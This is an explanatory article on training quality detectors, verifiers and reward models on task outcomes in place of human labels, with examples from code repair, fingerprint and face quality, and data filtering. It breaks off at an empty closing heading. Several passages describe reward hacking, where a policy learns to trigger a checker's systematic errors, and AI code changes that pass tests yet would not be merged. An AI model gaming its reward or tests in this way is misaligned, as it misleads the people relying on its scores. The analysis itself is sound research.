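# Training quality detectors on task outcomes instead of human labels: label noise and proxy mismatch

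## What outcome labels are and the two ways they fail

A quality detector is a model trained to score or classify how good something is, such as a photograph, a step in a mathematical argument or a change to a program. Reward models, verifiers and image-quality scorers are all quality detectors. They learn from examples with either human labels, which come from a person who looks at each item and judges it, or outcome labels, which come from a program that uses the item and records the result.

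Software repair is one example. In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) collected 2,438 tasks from 11 open-source Python projects. Each task consists of an issue (a bug report or feature request) from the project's history, a copy of the code from that time, and a set of tests. An AI agent reads the issue and edits the code without seeing the tests. If the edited code passes them, the change gets the label "good" without anyone needing to read it. The team used 1,318 successful and 1,318 failed attempts to train a language model to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an attempt had succeeded. An attempt's score is the probability of "yes" relative to "no".

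In this case, the item is the code change and the record of how the agent produced it, and the task is to make the program do what the issue asks. The checker is any program, test suite or model that turns a task result into a label, which here is the test suite. The detector is the fine-tuned language model. The target is the property people want the detector to measure, and it appears nowhere in the training data. For a code change, the target is probably something like "a competent maintainer would accept this". Papers in this field often use "verifier" for both the checker and the detector, so readers need to work out which one a given result concerns.

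A detector is useful even when the training tasks have tests, because new bug reports usually come without tests, and running tests requires a working installation of the project. *Dockerless* (2026), a newer detector for code changes, learned from pass/fail results on held-out tests but can score a change without installing the project.

Outcome labels have four common sources:

- A checker can examine a finished output, as when tests run on a code change or a script compares a final answer with an answer key.
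- For an unfinished output, a model can make many rollouts (a rollout is one sampled attempt to complete the task from a given point), and the share that succeed becomes the label.
- For an input such as a photograph, the label can be how well a downstream model performs on it, for instance whether a face-recognition system finds the right person.
- For a document, the label can be the measured effect on a model of training on that document.

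### Why people use them

The main attraction of outcome labels is that they cost less than human labels. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI describe PRM800K, a set of human labels for training a process reward model, a quality detector that scores each step of a piece of reasoning. Labellers produced 1,085,590 step labels. After the team discarded quality-control items and unfinished work, about 800,000 remained, covering 75,000 solutions to 12,000 mathematics problems. For most of the project, labellers first had to pass a 30-question screening test, and the team removed those whose accuracy later slipped. Even so, *DeepSeekMath* (2024) puts the share of wrong labels in PRM800K at about 20%. Lightman and colleagues also trained a detector on outcome labels. A script graded 100 solutions per problem by their final answers, which gave a training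 set roughly ten times as large with no step-by-step human judgement. The detector trained on human labels still performed better.

Outcome labels also take work, but most of it comes at the start. Pan and colleagues needed about 200 hours of human work to get the tests running, or roughly five minutes per task, and could then label as many attempts as they had computing power for. This matters most in reinforcement learning, which needs labels faster than any team of annotators could produce them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the training run for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which took 10,400 steps with 512 attempts in each, or more than five million graded attempts.

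Annotators also can't judge some qualities, however much they are paid. A person can say whether a photograph looks sharp, but can't directly see what a particular recognition system needs from it. No one can read a web page and tell how much training on it would improve a language model.

### False positives and false negatives

A checker produces a false positive when it labels a bad item "good" and a false negative when it labels a good item "bad". The table shows an invented set of 1,000 code changes, of which 200 are actually good.

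| | Really good (200) | Really bad (800) |
|---|---|---|
| Label "good" | 180 correct labels | 40 false positives |
| Label "bad" | 20 false negatives | 760 correct labels |

The false-positive rate is the share of bad items labeled "good", here 40 of 800, or 5%. The false-negative rate is the share of good items labeled "bad", here 20 of 200, or 10%. The share of "good" labels that are wrong is 40 of 220, or 18%, and depends on both error rates and on how common good items are. If only 20 of the 1,000 changes were good, the same checker would produce about 49 false positives and 18 true ones, so nearly three-quarters of its "good" labels would be wrong.

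Two checkers with the same error rates can still differ in which items they get wrong. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the item is truly good or bad, while the chance of a systematic error depends on some feature of the item, such as its format or length. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) use this distinction in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* to study how checkers affect the models trained on them. They point out that random error rates stay constant during training, but systematic error rates can drift because a model can learn to produce or avoid the feature that triggers the error.

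### Label noise and proxy mismatch

Running the tests for a code change a thousand times on a flawless machine would eliminate some wrong labels but not others.

Rerunning tests helps catch flaky ones, which can both pass and fail on the same code. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of repeated sampling, found flaky test suites in 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 software-repair tasks. Two of those problems involve Python sets, which have no fixed order, and some AI-written fixes passed only when the elements happened to come out in the right order. *Veritas* (2026), a system for building and auditing checkers, requires the same verdict on three runs, but a test that wrongly fails one time in ten would still meet that requirement 73% of the time. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) cites an earlier project, FlakeFlagger,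 that ran each test suite 10,000 times. Even then, a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs has a 37% chance of never showing up, though a failure that rare spoils very few labels.

Rerunning the tests doesn't expose a bug that none of them exercises, so the faulty change passes every time. Likewise, a correct change fails every time if a test requires a detail that the issue never mentioned. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* documents both faults in a widely used benchmark. Removing them requires assuming a checker that always correctly determines whether the program behaves as the issue describes, which is a stronger assumption than repetition.

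Label noise is error in recording the outcome, including errors caused by flaky results and gaps in the tests. A checker that recorded every outcome correctly would remove it. Proxy mismatch is the difference between the outcome and the target that would remain even then. For example, a change can do exactly what the issue asks and still be so convoluted that no maintainer would want it.

*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) shows both kinds of failure in pull requests (PRs), which are proposed code changes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of three Python projects review 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a machine had written each change. They would have rejected roughly half of the test-passing changes, even after an adjustment for noise in their decisions.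 Some of these changes failed to fix the issue or broke other code, so the tests had missed a bug. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which better tests of behaviour would still not have caught.

That adjustment was large because the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes they reviewed, even though their projects had already merged them all. Human judgement is the closest available measure of the target here, and it is noisy too. The AI systems in the study also date from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the balance between missed bugs and poor style may be different for current systems.

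Whether an error counts as label noise or proxy mismatch depends on how one defines the outcome. If the outcome is "these tests passed", a bug the tests miss is mismatch, because the label correctly records that they passed. Gupta and Joshi (2026) make the same point about mathematics in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies. A solution that reaches the right answer through flawed steps is correct if the designer wanted right answers, but a false positive if the designer wanted valid reasoning. A false-positive rate therefore means little unless the reader knows what counted as good. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. More runs and better tests reduce label noise but not proxy mismatch, which takes a different outcome or some human judgement to reduce.

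### Three uses of a detector

The damage a wrong label does depends on how people use the detector. It is smallest when the detector scores a fixed set of items, for example to filter a dataset or to estimate how many of an agent's changes work. Each wrong score then affects only one item, and random errors partly cancel in an average.

Selecting the best of many attempts relies more heavily on the detector's scores. With a single attempt per task, Pan and colleagues' agent solved 20.6% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened set of 500. When it made 16 attempts and the detector chose among them, it solved 32.0%. At least one of the 16 attempts succeeded on 42.8% of tasks, so the detector captured about half of the possible gain. Because the highest-scoring attempt is selected, one bad attempt with an inflated score is enough to lose a task, and this becomes more likely with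 more candidates. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) found in *SWE-RM* that detectors trained on fewer than 5,000 examples could do worse as the number of candidates grew.

The most demanding use is training a policy, the model that produces the items and that reinforcement learning adjusts in response to their scores. The scores change what the policy produces next, so an error that the policy can reproduce becomes more common as training goes on. Reward hacking occurs when a policy gets high scores without achieving the target. Egashira and colleagues show this by tracking the average reward that the imperfect checker gives during training and the average that a perfect one would give. DeepSeek cited reward hacking as a reason not to use learned detectors when training R1 on reasoning problems, and instead took the rewards directly from answer checks and test cases.

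A detector that is good at picking the best attempt can still fail as a source of reward in training. Shum and colleagues compared two detectors trained on test results. Using them to pick the best attempt raised the success rate by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. When the detectors supplied the reward for training, one led to steady improvement and the other to collapse. The detector that led to collapse was worse at separating good attempts from bad across the whole range, and its scores matched the actual chance of success less closely. Picking the best attempt depends mainly on the top of the ranking, whereas a policy in training receives a reward for every attempt.

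### Reinforcement learning on checked outcomes

The method trains a policy, here a language model, by trial and error. The model receives a question and writes several answers, with enough randomness that they differ. A checker gives each answer a reward, usually 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make the higher-reward answers more probable and the others less probable. This requires no worked solutions. DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each question, and its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

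The size and direction of each adjustment depend on a number called the advantage. *DeepSeekMath* introduced a version that compares each answer only with the others in its group:

A<sub>i</sub> = (r<sub>i</sub> − mean(r<sub>1</sub>, …, r<sub>G</sub>)) / std(r<sub>1</sub>, …, r<sub>G</sub>)

Here G is the number of answers in the group, r<sub>i</sub> is the reward for answer i, and std is the standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training reinforces a correct answer more strongly when fewer answers in the group are correct. If only one of the eight is correct, its advantage is +2.65.

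If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the policy learns nothing from the group. For a question that the policy gets right with probability p, the chance of such a group is p<sup>G</sup> + (1 − p)<sup>G</sup>. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) describes an extreme case, a small model that answered only 0.08% of questions correctly. At that rate, 99.4% of groups of eight would have been entirely wrong. A different prompt raised the success rate to 18.3%, and 80% of groups then carried some signal.

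Uniform groups are common in less extreme cases too, because a given model tends to get a question either nearly always right or nearly always wrong. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) logged 800 groups of four answers during one training run on grade-school mathematics. About 55% of the groups were all wrong and 14.5% were all right, so the model learned nothing from 69% of them. If every question had had the same 25% chance of success, only 32% of groups would have been uniform. Increasing the group size from four to eight raised accuracy after training from 28.4% to 81.7%.

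A label error can give one of these groups a misleading training signal when it would otherwise have none. Suppose all eight answers to a hard question are wrong and the checker passes one by mistake. That answer now has an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight with rewards of 0 and 1, and training makes it more probable. Random mistakes like this tend to cancel out over many thousands of groups because they favour no particular kind of wrong answer. But if the mistakes depend on a keyword or a format, they push the policy in the same direction every time.

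## When usefulness for a task is the quality wanted

Outcome labels make most sense when people want an item only for what it does in a task. The argument for them then has three premises:

1. The people using the detector want the task to succeed, and want nothing else from the item.
2. They can measure how much each item helped.
3. The detector will score items for the same task, carried out in much the same way.

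If all three are true, the outcome is the target, and a human label is only a guess at it. Code changes don't meet all three conditions, because maintainers also want readable code. Biometrics, which identifies people from their fingerprints, faces or irises, comes much closer, and researchers in that field have trained quality detectors on outcomes for more than twenty years.

### Fingerprints

Biometric systems depend on matchers, programs that compare two images and return a similarity score. If the score passes a threshold, the system treats the images as coming from the same person. Schlett, Rathgeb and colleagues (2020) explain in *Face Image Quality Assessment*, a survey of more than 60 publications, that the international standard separates three aspects of an image's quality. Character is what belongs to the body itself, such as a scar. Fidelity is how faithfully the image reproduces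 its source. Utility is how well the image serves recognition, which is what researchers in the field usually mean by quality. General-purpose image scorers, which mostly try to predict how good a picture looks to people, have performed poorly at predicting the utility of face images.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released the first public fingerprint detector of this kind. To make its labels, Tabassi, Wilson and Watson (2004), in *Fingerprint Image Quality*, compared each print with a second print of the same finger, which gave a match score, and with prints from many other people, which gave non-match scores. They then calculated a normalised match score:

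o(x) = (s<sub>match</sub> − mean(s<sub>non-match</sub>)) / std(s<sub>non-match</sub>)

Suppose a print scores 120 against its partner, while its scores against strangers' prints average 20 with a standard deviation of 10. Its normalised score is 10, so the matcher is very unlikely to confuse it with anyone else's. If it had scored 35 against its partner, the normalised score would be 1.5, and some strangers' prints would probably score higher.

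The team first tried to predict these normalised scores directly, but no regression explained more than 30% of their variation. They then divided the scores into five levels, from "excellent" to "poor", and trained a neural network to predict the level from 11 measurements of a single image, such as the proportion of the image with clear ridges and the number of reliable minutiae (the points where ridges end or split).

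The five levels worked well on matchers that the team had not used to make the labels. The table shows the share of same-finger pairs that each of two commercial matchers accepted at a fixed threshold. The pairs are of right index fingers and come from a US border-control dataset that the team had kept out of training.

| Predicted quality | Matcher F (helped make the labels) | Matcher A (did not) |
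|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 99.7% | 98.8% |
| Very good | 99.4% | 98.1% |
| Good | 99.3% | 96.7% |
| Fair | 95.0% | 83.2% |
| Poor | 92.6% | 62.0% |

In the same test, the matchers also sometimes accepted prints from two different people as a match. Matcher F did this in 0.4% of comparisons with excellent prints and 4.8% with poor ones. For matcher A, the rate fell from 1.7% with excellent prints to 0.8% with poor ones, presumably because a badly smudged print doesn't look much like any other print. Such a print helps someone who wants to get past a watch list, but not someone who wants to unlock a door. So even here, the people using the detector have to decide which failures they care about before "useful" has a definite meaning.

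### Getting one label from two images

A match score describes a pair of images, but the detector takes only one of them as input. Either image, or both, could have caused a poor score. Schlett and colleagues call this the "quality paradox", and every method of making labels from matcher scores has to deal with it.

Tabassi and colleagues assumed that the worse fingerprint in a pair determines how well the two match, which agreed with earlier NIST tests. They didn't know which print was worse, so at first they gave both the same label. A good print paired with a bad one therefore got the label "poor", a false negative.

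These errors could be very common. Suppose 4% of prints are poor, independently of their partners, and a pair fails whenever it contains a poor print. About 7.8% of pairs would fail, and nearly all would contain one good and one poor print, so 49% of the "poor" labels would be given to good prints. The real figure is probably lower, because a finger with dry or worn skin tends to give two poor prints.

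A network can still learn something from labels this bad. In the example, every poor print gets the label "poor", but only 4% of good prints do, so the two groups remain easy to tell apart. Tabassi and colleagues made use of this by training twice. After the first round, they used the network's predictions to decide which print in each pair was worse. In the second round, they gave that print full weight and ignored its partner, or gave each print half weight if the predictions were equal.

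Hernandez-Ortega, Galbally and colleagues (2019), who built the face-photograph detector *FaceQnet*, tried to make sure that one image in every pair was good. They took photographs of 300 celebrities from a large public collection, scored them with software that checks compliance with the International Civil Aviation Organization's passport-photo standard, and chose each person's highest-scoring photograph as the reference. FaceNet, a face-recognition network, then measured how similar every other photograph of that person was to the reference. That similarity, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, became the label. If the reference is perfect, any low score must be due to the other photograph.

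The references came from Google Images, though, so the best available picture of an actor may be much worse than a passport photo. Images also get higher labels the more they resemble a frontal picture with a neutral expression. That suits a system that compares travellers with their passports better than one that compares frames of security video with each other, where two side views of the same person might match well.

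Even so, the detector's scores also predicted errors by a commercial matcher that was not used in training. Hernandez-Ortega and colleagues split two sets of test photographs into thirds by predicted quality, and in both sets the matcher's error rates fell from the lowest-quality third to the highest.

Schlett and colleagues describe two later approaches that don't need a perfect reference. PCNet trains on pairs of photographs, predicting a quality for each and adjusting the predictions until the lower of the two agrees with the pair's match score. SDD-FIQA compares each photograph with randomly chosen pictures of the same person and of other people, then uses the distance between the two sets of scores as the label. Because each label draws on many comparisons, one bad picture has much less influence on it.

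### Human ratings against matcher scores

*Automatic Face Image Quality Prediction* (Best-Rowden and Jain, 2017) tested whether outcome labels produce a better detector than human labels by building both kinds of detector from the same photographs. The photographs came from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a collection of 13,233 news photographs of 5,749 people.

For the human labels, the researchers hired workers through Amazon's crowdsourcing service and asked them which face in each pair had better quality. They kept the answers of 194 workers, who each judged 1,001 pairs. A statistical method then estimated the rating each worker would have given every photograph, and the median across workers became the photograph's label. The process cost less than $1,000 and took less than a day.

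The researchers used the same normalised score as NIST for the outcome labels, calculated separately for two commercial matchers and one neural network. These labels took human work too, because the researchers hand-picked the best photograph of each of the 1,680 people who had more than one, to use as a reference. They then compared these people's other 7,484 photographs with the references.

Before training any detector, the researchers checked the labels by discarding the lowest-rated photographs and measuring how far the false non-match rate fell. This rate is the share of same-person comparisons that a matcher wrongly rejects. Discarding photographs by either kind of label reduced errors, but errors fell much faster with the matcher labels. This was inevitable, because the researchers had calculated those labels from the same scores they used to count errors.

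The advantage disappeared once a detector had to predict the labels from new photographs. On LFW, discarding the 5% of photographs with the lowest predicted quality reduced the false non-match rate by about 2%, whichever labels the detector had learned from. Best-Rowden and Jain then used detectors to choose images for the matcher from IJB-A, a harder collection with several images or video frames of each person in varied poses. A detector trained on matcher scores did well for one commercial matcher but much worse for the neural network. Detectors trained on human ratings helped both, and one of them reduced the false non-match rate from 42.0% to 28.5% for the commercial matcher and from 47.7% to 31.5% for the network.

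Hernandez-Ortega and colleagues, citing a 2018 journal version of this work, report that human-perceived quality predicted recognition more accurately. The 2017 paper concluded that a detector could reproduce human ratings more accurately than matcher scores, which is a different claim from predicting recognition. The rank correlation between predicted and actual labels was 0.585 for human ratings and between 0.442 and 0.558 for the three matchers. In recognition tests, the two kinds of detector performed about equally on LFW, and the kind trained on human ratings did slightly better for one of the two matchers on IJB-A.

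Best-Rowden and Jain say matcher scores are harder to predict because each matcher has its own quirks and each score also depends on the other photograph in the pair. A detector that sees one photograph can't learn anything about the other, so the raw matcher labels are so effective partly because they contain information that no single-image detector could have. The accuracy of a label is therefore a poor predictor of how good a detector trained on it will be.

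The use of faces probably also matters. People recognise faces all day, so they may be drawing on real skill when they judge one photograph better than another. Few people outside forensic laboratories have identified anyone from a fingerprint. Expertise does seem to help there, since Olsen (2015) found that fingerprint examiners' quality assessments had some bearing on same-finger match scores. There would be less reason to expect people's ratings to hold up this well for a task they can't do at all.

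### Labels from several models

A label from one matcher shows which images work well with that matcher. This is an advantage if the detector will only be used with that matcher. But organisations replace their matchers and exchange images with others who use different ones, so most developers want a detector that works with more than one matcher.

One solution is to keep only the labels on which several matchers agree. NIST's 2004 detector was trained on prints that three matchers had placed in the same quality level. For its successor, Tabassi, Olsen and colleagues (2021), in *NFIQ 2 NIST Fingerprint Image Quality*, labelled a print "high utility" only if its same-finger score reached the 90th percentile for every participating matcher. They labelled a print "low utility" only if its score was so low that a matcher set to allow one false match in 10,000 would reject it. The 2004 detector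 also had to place the print confidently in its top or bottom level. This left 6,629 training images, split almost equally between high and low. NFIQ 2 gives a new print a score from 0 to 100, which is the estimated probability that it belongs to the high group.

Such strict agreement gives clean labels but leaves out the hard cases, including prints that one matcher reads easily and another can't read, and prints that the original detector scored wrongly. The errors that remain could matter, because border and identity systems in the United States, the European Union and India all require a measure of fingerprint quality. In slides from a biometrics vendor, Lessman (2021) points out that prints that look better sometimes get lower NFIQ 2 scores, which isn't necessarily a fault, since the scores aren't meant to measure looks. His finding that the same artificial print scored 62, 67 or 76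 depending on the size of the blank canvas around it is harder to excuse, although he adds that this variation has only a marginal effect on classification accuracy.

The label can also record disagreement between models. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2026) did this in *ML-CLIPSim* for ordinary photographs that a machine will process after compression. They made 66 damaged versions of each of 2,000 photographs, using compression, blur, noise and colour changes, and paired versions of the same photograph that had about the same amount of pixel-level damage. They then ran seven vision models, which between them classify images, find objects and trace their outlines, on both versions in each pair. The label was the share of models for which the first version changed the output less than the second did, compared with the output on the original. This produced 327,241 labelled pairs without any human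 judgement.

On new pairs, the resulting detector predicted the models' preference 82.8% of the time. LPIPS, a widely used measure of how similar two images look to people, did so 80.4% of the time, so human-style quality was already a good guide to the models' preferences. The difference was larger when Ding and colleagues used each measure to train an image compressor. They tested the compressed images on InternVL3, a model that answers questions about images and was not used to make the labels. On a test about which objects an image contains, the compressor trained on the new detector needed 58% less data than one trained to minimise pixel error to reach the same performance. The compressor trained on LPIPS needed 21% less. With Qwen2.5-VL, another question-answering model, the reductions were 31% and 21%.

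Ding and colleagues argue that votes from several models reduce the bias of any one of them. This is plausible, but they didn't train a detector on a single model's votes for comparison. Best-Rowden and Jain's uneven results with matcher labels are more direct evidence that such labels don't always work equally well for every model.

Adding models also doesn't correct a mistake they share, because the label is based on whether the output stays stable, regardless of whether it was right. If all seven models mistake a husky for a wolf in the original photograph, the version that preserves the mistake wins the vote.

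### Choosing text to train a language model

Developers of language models collect far more web text than they want to use, and much of it is junk, so many filter it with a quality detector. They pick a small collection they trust, such as Wikipedia, books or well-written answers to questions, and train a classifier to tell it apart from ordinary web pages. They then score every web page with the classifier and keep the top fraction. The developers of GPT-3, LLaMA and PaLM all did some version of this.

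These labels record which collection a document came from. Someone chose the trusted collection because it seemed well written or informative, but nobody measured whether each document in it would improve a model. The usual explanation is that the method works because it finds web pages resembling the trusted collection.

In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation by training models with 350 million parameters on web text filtered with varying strictness, using several trusted collections. Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. If the filter was finding text like the trusted collection, stricter filtering should also have made the models better at predicting that collection's text, but it often made them worse. For two of the collections, a model trained on strictly filtered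 text predicted the trusted text worse than one trained on unfiltered web pages.

The reason lies in what the classifier learns. If it is trained perfectly on equal numbers of documents from each pile, its score for a document x is

s(x) = p<sub>trusted</sub>(x) / (p<sub>trusted</sub>(x) + p<sub>web</sub>(x))

where each p is the probability of finding that document in the pile. A document can therefore score well by being rare on the web, even if it isn't typical of the trusted collection. Suppose one kind of document makes up four in a million of both piles. Its score is 0.5. Another kind makes up only one in a million of the trusted pile but one in ten million of the web pile, and its score is 0.91. The filter prefers the second kind, although it is four times rarer in the collection that is supposed to define quality.

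The classifier therefore mostly removes text that is typical of the web. It also gives low scores to trusted documents that look like ordinary web pages, so in effect it filters the trusted collection too. When Nait Saada and colleagues divided one trusted collection into ten groups by score, they found that stricter filtering steadily improved the models' predictions on the top group and made them sharply worse on the bottom one. The top group was also the closest to the science questions. This helps explain why they found that training on filtered web text can beat training on the trusted collection, even when that collection is large enough to train on.

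In principle, a developer could label a document by its measured benefit, by training one model with the document and another without it and recording the difference in their test results. One page among billions changes a model far too little for this to work, so the practical options are to measure groups of documents, use small models, or train a detector on a limited number of measurements and use it to estimate the benefit of the remaining documents.

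Nait Saada and colleagues propose a way to compare the quality of groups of documents. With perfect training, messy text would be the best training data for a model meant to predict messy text. If training on clean text makes the model better at predicting messy text, the clean text must be easier to learn from, and in that sense it is of higher quality. Mixtures of clean and deliberately corrupted documents passed this test, even with small models, but the groups that the classifier had ranked by quality did not. The researchers suggest that the classifier's scores mainly reflect style and subject matter.

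The classifier was still useful, since it raised test scores. But the evidence for it comes from measuring the trained models, and its developers' idea of good writing was a poor explanation of why it worked.

The filter gave the best ARC-Easy results when ARC-Easy itself was the trusted collection. In that case, stricter filtering also improved predictions on the trusted text. This is about the closest the method gets to labelling documents by their usefulness for a task, and the third premise is a problem here. People will use a language model for much more than school science questions, and a filter that is too specialised can throw away text that other tasks need. In one sign of this, accuracy on the science questions fell when the researchers filtered very strictly for similarity to a collection of mathematical web pages.

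### Errors in human labels

A fair comparison also checks human labels for these problems. A person who rates a photograph for a recognition system is predicting how well the system will perform on it, and can be wrong. Best-Rowden and Jain cite an earlier study in which eight people rated 98 police photographs and their ratings barely correlated with an algorithm's measure of quality.

Human labels are also noisy. In Best-Rowden and Jain's data, the average rank correlation between two workers' ratings was only 0.37, even though the workers were experienced, had approval ratings of at least 99% on earlier jobs, and had passed a short test with obvious answers. The self-consistency check was lenient, since each worker judged 21 pairs twice and needed to give consistent answers on only 10 of them. The errors in PRM800K's step labels suggest that training and screening don't remove the noise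 either.

Averaging can deal with a lot of this noise. If the average correlation between two raters is r, and their errors are independent, the Spearman–Brown formula estimates how closely the average rating of k people would agree with that of another k people:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.37, this gives 0.85 for ten raters and 0.99 for 194. These figures are rough, because Best-Rowden and Jain took medians and inferred most of the ratings statistically. Still, a second panel of the same size would probably rank the photographs in almost the same order, even though any two of its members would disagree a good deal.

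That agreement would show only that the panel's opinion is stable. Human labels, like outcome labels, can have both label noise and proxy mismatch, and averaging reduces only the noise. If everyone prefers a smiling face but the matcher works better with a neutral one, averaging ratings from 194 people instead of ten makes the wrong answer more consistent.

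## Random label errors and how much a learner can tolerate

Averaging makes a panel's ratings more reliable because many people rate the same photograph. An outcome label usually comes from one run of one checker, so there is nothing to average for any one item. But a detector effectively averages across similar items during training. If it trains on thousands of similar code changes, it learns roughly what share of them passed, and random errors shift that share by an amount that is easy to calculate.

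Let p be the true chance that an item with certain features is good, and write FPR and FNR for the checker's false-positive and false-negative rates. An item can get the label "good" because it is good and the checker passes it, or because it is bad and the checker passes it by mistake. Adding the two gives

P(label "good") = (1 − FNR) × p + FPR × (1 − p) = FPR + J × p

where J = 1 − FPR − FNR. This is the Youden index, which is also the share of good items that pass minus the share of bad items that pass. A perfect checker has a J of 1. A checker that passes good and bad items equally often has a J of 0, and one that passes bad items more often than good ones has a negative J. The formula depends on the errors being random, so that the same two rates apply to every item.

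Suppose a checker has a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 30%, so J is 0.6. Items that are certain to be bad get the label "good" 10% of the time, and items that are certain to be good get it 70% of the time. An item with a 20% chance of being good gets the label 22% of the time, one with a 50% chance gets it 40% of the time, and one with a 90% chance gets it 64% of the time. The label rates are closer together than the true chances but in the same order, which is the case whenever J is positive. With enough labels, a detector trained on this checker's output would rank items just as well as one trained on perfect labels, and ranking is all that matters for choosing the best of several attempts.

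The correct cut-off does move. Someone who wants to keep every item that is more likely good than bad should accept scores above 0.4. A cut-off of 0.5 would throw out every item whose true chance of being good is below 67%. If the two error rates are equal, the cut-off stays at 0.5. Anyone who knows the error rates can recover the true chance from the score with p = (score − FPR) / J. The same formula corrects a count. In the earlier example of 1,000 code changes, the checker passed 220 with a false-positive rate of 5% and a false-negative rate of 10%, so the true share of good changes is (0.22 − 0.05) / 0.85, or 20%.

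The lasting effect of random errors is that the detector needs more labels. Suppose one kind of change is good 50% of the time and another 60%. With the checker above, their pass rates are 40% and 46%, so the detector has to distinguish them by a difference of six points instead of ten. Because sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, this takes about 1/J<sup>2</sup> times as many labels as it would without errors, which is 2.8 times as many here and about 100 times as many at a J of 0.1.

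This rule underestimates the number of labels needed when good items are rare. Distinguishing a true rate of 1% from one of 2% takes about 18 times as many labels with this checker as with a perfect one, because nearly all the passes are false positives and random variation in their number makes the few true positives hard to detect.

*Learning from Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) showed that a learner can still find a nearly correct rule if each label has the same chance of being flipped and that chance is below one half. Its bound on the number of examples grows in proportion to 1/J<sup>2</sup>. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) allowed different rates for the two kinds of error and showed how to adjust the training loss so that, on average, it equals the loss on correct labels. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*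 (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) showed that a learner can optimise its ranking without knowing the error rates, but generally needs some knowledge of them to choose a cut-off.

All of this assumes that the detector learns the average label for each kind of item. A large network trained for too long on a small dataset can instead memorise individual labels, including the wrong ones.

### What happens to a policy

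The same formula applies to rewards. If a checker's errors are random, the average reward is FPR for a wrong answer and FPR + J for a right one. Comparing each answer with the rest of its group removes the shared FPR and leaves a difference of J between right and wrong answers.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used this to work out how a policy changes during training. Let b be the share of its answers to a question that are bad. For GRPO, the group-comparison method from *DeepSeekMath*, they derive

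db/dt = −η × (J / σ) × b<sup>2</sup>(1 − b)<sup>2</sup>

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. The last factor is close to zero when almost all answers are good or almost all are bad, since there is then little to compare. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is positive, the share of bad answers falls towards zero. If J is zero, it has no tendency to move either way. If J is negative, it rises until nearly every answer is bad.

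According to the equation, a poor checker with a positive J slows learning but doesn't change its end result. Rad and colleagues estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the training needed. That estimate is right for a question the policy answers correctly half the time, if both error rates are 25%. For a question it answers correctly 5% of the time, the equation implies that learning is about four times slower, because the checker's mistakes on the many wrong answers add a lot of variation to the rewards.

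The researchers tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model from Alibaba, on 10,239 Python problems. They graded its answers with unit tests, then randomly flipped some of the results to set the error rate. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 training steps, with eight answers per group. The table shows the average share of 594 new problems that the trained model solved on the first attempt. Before training, it solved about 12.8%.

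| J | False positives | False negatives | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of learning changed where the theory predicted, and the drop just below zero was large. Accuracy at the end was still lower for every noisy checker, so the runs were too short to test whether noisy training eventually catches up.

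At a J of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues say this supports their predictions for late training, but those predictions imply that false negatives do more harm. The predicted share of bad answers eventually falls in proportion to 1/t<sup>2</sup> when there are no false negatives, but only in proportion to 1/t when there are some.

The σ in the equation offers a better explanation. Early in training, most answers were wrong. A checker that passes 70% of wrong answers fills each group with passes, so a right answer gets only a small advantage. A checker that passes no wrong answers and 30% of right ones gives few passes, but they all go to right answers, and each brings a large advantage. At the model's starting accuracy, the equation predicts that learning is about 2.3 times as fast with the second checker. In groups of eight, it would be only about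 25% faster, because nearly three-quarters of the second checker's groups would contain no passes and so provide no training signal.

The equation also implies that the order reverses once the policy gets more than half its answers right, with false negatives then slowing learning more than false positives. This might explain a conflicting result in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come from a checker). When two smaller Qwen2.5 models were trained on grade-school mathematics, false negatives reduced their accuracy faster than false positives did. Grade-school problems are easier, so the models may have spent more of their training getting over half their answers right. If so, neither kind of error is worse in general, and a developer choosing between a strict checker and a lenient one should consider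 how often the policy currently succeeds.

### Why experiments disagree about tolerance

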